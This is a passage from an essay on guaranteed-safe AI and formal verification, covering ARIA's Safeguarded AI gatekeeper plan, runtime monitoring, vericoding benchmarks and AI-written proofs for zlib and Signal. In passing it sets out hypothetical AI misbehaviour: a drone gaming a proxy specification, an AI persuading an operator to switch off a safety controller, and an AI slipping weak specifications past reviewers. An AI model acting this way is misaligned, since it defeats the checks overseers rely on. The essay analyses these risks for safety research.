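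Dickson's complaint that advocates expect proofs of zero risk is only partly fair. Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out in a comment that the 2024 framework requires a quantified bound on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that a guarantee that a machine will make a bioweapon at most 1% of the time is of little interest, especially when adversaries are looking for ways to misuse it. Martínez Suñé is right about the framework, but the bound must still be very small, as Dickson says. A bound of one in a billion would be extremely valuable, but it would require a model that is almost never wrong.

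Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it was too powerful for the help to matter. He has been right about proofs, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for surprising counterexamples, while people audit the results. So far there is less evidence for this than for AI's help with proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that researchers can learn models with a measurable abstraction error, roughly the accuracy lost by simplifying. It still presents verifiable world models as a goal for the next generation of AI agents.

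His last objection, again about the gap between a chip and its model, is that a proof doesn't establish that the machine in front of you is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but grants that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

### Goodhart's law and the gap between words and intent

Even with a perfect world model, designers would still have to decide what the specification should require. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, so designers often replace it with a proxy that they can define and measure. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the drone's specification requires its distance sensor to read at least 20 metres whenever people are nearby. This is a decent proxy for safety in ordinary flight, but an AI looking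 for the fastest route might discover that it can fly much closer to people by tilting the sensor towards the sky. It could then prove that this plan meets the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score. This gives limited protection, because the AI still has some other goal, such as speed, and the best plan for that goal often goes right up to the limits set by the specification, where small errors in the specification matter most.

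They also recommend writing specifications for whole systems. Engineers can formally define a collision, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. This simplifies the specification but moves some of the difficulty to the world model, which must then include how often the camera misses a pedestrian.

AI-written software has made the problem more urgent. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between an informal request and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap". It describes remedies that range from a few tests, which rule out likely misunderstandings, to full specifications. AI-generated postconditions (statements of what must be true when a program finishes) have caught real bugs that earlier methods missed.

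*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats a user's intent as the set U of programs that are correct for that user. A specification allows a set P of programs. If it fits a good description of the intent, it should satisfy P ⊇ U, so that it rules out nothing the user wants. Safety needs the reverse, P ⊆ U, so that everything the specification allows is acceptable. The weak sorting requirement that `cheat` met satisfies only the first condition. An approved list of DNA sequences aims for the second, but excludes some acceptable sequences.

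Some critics think no such scheme can be complete. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that perfectly safe AI is unattainable and that partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit that holds for any sound verification system, however fast the computer, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers of AI agents.

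Omohundro had already answered an older argument of this type by arguing that engineers need to verify only the programs they design to be verifiable. That is a good reply to the theorems, because a gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs is inconvenient but not dangerous. Yampolskiy's point about partial safety is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the harms the specification leaves out.

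### Are narrow guarantees enough?

Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the guarantee is not about the network's weights. Under the formal definition, the policy is then the network, the gatekeeper and a backup controller together, and a proof has to cover only what the gatekeeper lets through.

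He also argues that a world model just moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to do threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because regulators and the public can challenge assumptions they can see. But some methods assume much more than others. Keeping a computer off the internet requires assumptions about cables and radios, while proving that its advice is harmless requires assumptions about everyone who might follow it.

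In case the model is wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations don't match the model's predictions. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, which is what monitoring checks.

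Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. A powerful controller flies the drone while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The system keeps checking that the simple controller could still recover two steps from now, and switches to it if not. Each check can start from fresh measurements, so prediction errors don't build up, although the model can still be wrong at any step. The design doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as leaking a secret.

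Hatfield-Dodds's most important objection is that verified tools cannot replace safety work on general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the things it does best, so the risks from general systems will remain. A tool also becomes an agent once someone runs it in a loop that asks it for the best action and then carries that action out. Omohundro answers that infrastructure should block any action that comes without a proof. That would address the risk from such loops, but only where the infrastructure exists, so the political problem of making it compulsory remains.

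Ammann proposes starting more modestly, with well-understood uses such as power grids and supply chains, and with secure software, which would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that act through software tools. Its world model has to cover only the changes that matter to a contract, not the agent's reasoning, and a checker must accept a proof before a requested operation runs. The guarantee still assumes that the model is accurate and includes every relevant change, even those from outside.

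Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's reply. His best point, made in a comment on it, is that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss importance. For example, a proof that a grid controller never overloads a line doesn't prevent an AI from persuading the operator to switch the controller off. Ammann's scheme would address this by keeping a dangerous AI away from people and giving it only tasks with formal specifications. Another commenter asked how much valuable work that would leave for the AI, and the answer is unclear.

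He also called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. One reply was that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA and others would serve as tests.

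## What has been built: Safeguarded AI and AI-written verified software

In 2024 ARIA set out to build the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wanted, but it has since dropped much of that plan. Over the same period AI has become good at writing verified software, mostly without ARIA's help.

### The gatekeeper plan

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", and is due to end in late 2027.

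The original plan centred on a gatekeeper, a verified mechanism that checks a powerful AI's outputs before they take effect. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to balance supply and demand on its grid. Engineers write a model of the grid and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. The AI designs a controller and supplies a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check with little computation. The controller runs only if the gatekeeper accepts the certificate. ARIA hoped to show that this was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than as a general chatbot.

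The work had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the modelling languages and the checking software. A non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them. Other teams would prepare tests in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams had funding for this last part by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

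ARIA also hoped that if gatekeepers proved valuable in business, governments and companies might agree that powerful AI should operate only through them.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought ordinary models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought he would probably not award the £18 million to anyone. ARIA redirected the money to the tools.

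ARIA then dropped its planned second round of trials in physical systems. Ammann's programme explained that fast progress had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This weakens the original idea, because a gatekeeper protects the public from a dangerous AI only if people can't get the same AI without the gatekeeper. Once they can, a gatekeeper on the power grid still guards against mistakes by the grid's own controller, but not against an attacker who uses AI to break in.

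Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity.

The HACMS programme, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, was a good precedent for this. Engineers built vehicle software from formally verified components, including seL4, and the components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even on a piloted helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle was the amount of labour required. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of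 proof.

Ammann's programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can lower that cost for software and hardware in real use. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams funded through the cybersecurity call work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. These attacks matter because a hacker will look for whatever the specification left out.

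These projects are too new to have produced results. The earlier work on physical systems has produced some groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of what they do, which is still far from having an AI run a supply chain under a guarantee.

### What the new toolkit is supposed to do

The toolkit starts with a common modelling language. Engineers describe moving parts with differential equations, random events with Markov processes, and software with other formalisms. A model of a power grid may need all of them. Ammann wants one language for expressing and combining these descriptions and specifications, such as a limit on how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She compares the proposed language to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most databases.

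The certificates are easier to understand from an example. Suppose a drone is d metres inside its permitted area. Each second, a gust pushes it one metre towards the boundary with probability 1/3, and otherwise it moves one metre further in. Consider the function V(d) = 2⁻ᵈ, which equals 1 at the boundary. Its average value one second later is

(1/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + (2/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵈ.

So V does not increase on average. By a standard theorem, the probability that the drone ever leaves is then at most the value of V at the start. If the drone starts 20 metres inside, this bound is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, however long it flies.

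A function like V is called a supermartingale certificate. Finding one can be hard, but checking this one took a line of algebra. For complicated systems, an AI can train a neural network to serve as V, and a small trusted program can check it. Ammann's programme funds a University of Birmingham project on such certificates.

The certificate depends entirely on the world model's gust probability. If gusts actually overpower it half the time, the drone is certain to leave eventually. The checker would still accept the certificate, because it only checks the algebra against the model.

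The second part of the toolkit is a system for storing and checking the work of large numbers of AI agents. Each agent would work on its own copy of a shared database and could require a valid proof for a new entry. Agents could also record failed attempts so that others don't have to repeat them.

The interfaces people use should show them counterexamples, hidden assumptions and odd cases. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", since a kernel can check the proofs. For the weak sorting requirement, a good tool might show that a program could turn the list 3, 1, 2 into an empty list, and prompt the user to decide whether that is acceptable.

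AI would also help write the specifications, so people would again have to trust it to some extent. An AI could cheat more easily by suggesting a slightly weak requirement than by attacking the kernel. Ammann's open questions include whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Under the original idea of proof-carrying code, safety wasn't supposed to depend on the answer.

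Lean has no announced role in any of this. None of the programme's 22 theory projects has Lean in its title, and many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Dalrymple wants AI to write code with a proof "verified by a trusted kernel", but doesn't say which one.

### How well AI can write verified code

In vericoding, an AI writes code together with a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the manuals of mathematical software.

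They removed existing code and proofs and asked nine general-purpose models to fill the gaps. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. A script rejected known tricks, such as the Lean keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a statement provisionally without a proof.

| Language | Specifications collected | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
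|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The usually quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% are in the last column, so no single model did that well. The Lean figure covers 2,361 tasks. Bursuc and colleagues report separately on another 4,006 Lean tasks. These have weaker specifications, which are easier to prove, and the nine models together solved 42% of them.

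Lean scored low partly because the AI had to find more of each proof itself, not because of a fault in Lean's kernel. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes this difference as a "search barrier" for Lean and a "syntax barrier" for the other two. The models had also learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They did worst on tasks that used a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and together they solved 7.6% of these.

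Bursuc and colleagues then read a sample of the successful solutions, five from each source in each language. About 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that someone, usually an AI, had translated badly. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the AI met the specification it was given but proved something other than what people originally wanted. This suggests that the mistake in the first sorting specification is common.

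AI was already improving quickly. On an older test, in which a model adds the missing proof hints to finished Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. (The paper's abstract gives 96%, but that again combines several models.)

These scores are out of date, since the best models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the tasks were also small, with solutions under 100 lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds a more realistic test, in which an AI must complete Lean proofs inside an existing code library.

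The projects of 2026 are much larger. In February the company Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on verified programming from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, into Lean. The translation took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

### Compression and crashes

Lean-zip, Claude's Lean version of zlib, provably returns any file under a gigabyte intact after compressing and decompressing it. Lean accepts a proof of the same guarantee at once for a program that compresses nothing:

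```lean
theorem roundTrip (x : ByteArray) : id (id x) = x := rfl
```

The function `id` returns its input unchanged, and here it plays the part of both compressor and decompressor.

A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software the program runs on. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a tester used Claude to attack a program with Lean proofs. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The tester did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs.

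In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem tried a different approach to specifications, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Many open-source libraries already have fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic turned each test, which checks only the inputs tried, into a theorem that the library does not crash on any input below a size limit.

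*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs, drawn from 123 libraries, exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Rocq's kernel, not Lean's, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

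Claude produced about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The approach works because almost nobody wants a library to crash, so the people who wrote the tests had already written most of the specification. But not crashing is a weak requirement, because a library that ignored its input and did nothing would also meet it. Someone therefore has to confirm that the libraries Claude patched still work as intended.

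The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, compiled for a RISC-V processor and running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and the same source code compiles to different machine code for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

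A few weeks is far less than the 20 person-years that went into seL4, but the seL4 proof establishes far more. It shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, not just that it doesn't crash.

Anthropic's project also included some stronger specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. That requirement rules out a program that merely copies its input, but it doesn't guarantee small files, because the format allows uncompressed blocks.

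Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of Python. No proof could show that the description itself was right, so the researchers tested it by running 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

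### Signal, verified in Lean

The best example for Lean came in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified central security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents proved, for example, that someone who steals a user's keys today can't read earlier messages, and that conversations become secure again after such a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones.

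One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and people approved them. Other agents wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this step gatekeeping. It is close to ARIA's original idea, except that the AI produces a proof about software instead of a controller for a power grid.

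The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and the description of the processor. Nobody needs to read the proof itself, which is about 250 times as long as the trusted part, so this is a good example of the concentration of trust that Ammann describes. Still, 26,000 lines is about three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in any of them could weaken the guarantee.

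### Who was right about software?

Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would make it easy to write code with proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, was also right to expect AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof the AI writes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this has happened, a year after publishing the post "Test, don't (just) verify". He adds that hearing a system is formally verified still doesn't make him confident in it, since such systems can have bugs.

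The critics were right that the difficulty would move to specifications and models. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this happens as proofs become easier to produce. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, asked Claude to formalize a software package in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this excellent bug-finding, but it doesn't show that the package is correct.

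Dickson's prediction that AI wouldn't help with specifications until too late looks too pessimistic for software, given that an agent wrote the specifications for Signal. His prediction remains untested for the physical world. Every system verified in these projects is a program, and its world model is a description of a processor and sometimes an operating system. Engineers designed both and can look up how they are meant to behave in a manual, but nobody has a comparable manual for a human body or a crowd.

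Verified software now exists, so Hatfield-Dodds's charge of vaporware no longer holds. But his main objection was about general AI, and none of these projects verifies the behaviour of a general AI model. The proofs Claude wrote are about compression and file formats, and no one has proved anything about the model itself. ARIA's work on containing AI agents comes closest. A verified container could limit which files and networks an AI can reach, regardless of what happens inside its neural network, but it couldn't stop the AI from misleading the people it is allowed to talk to.
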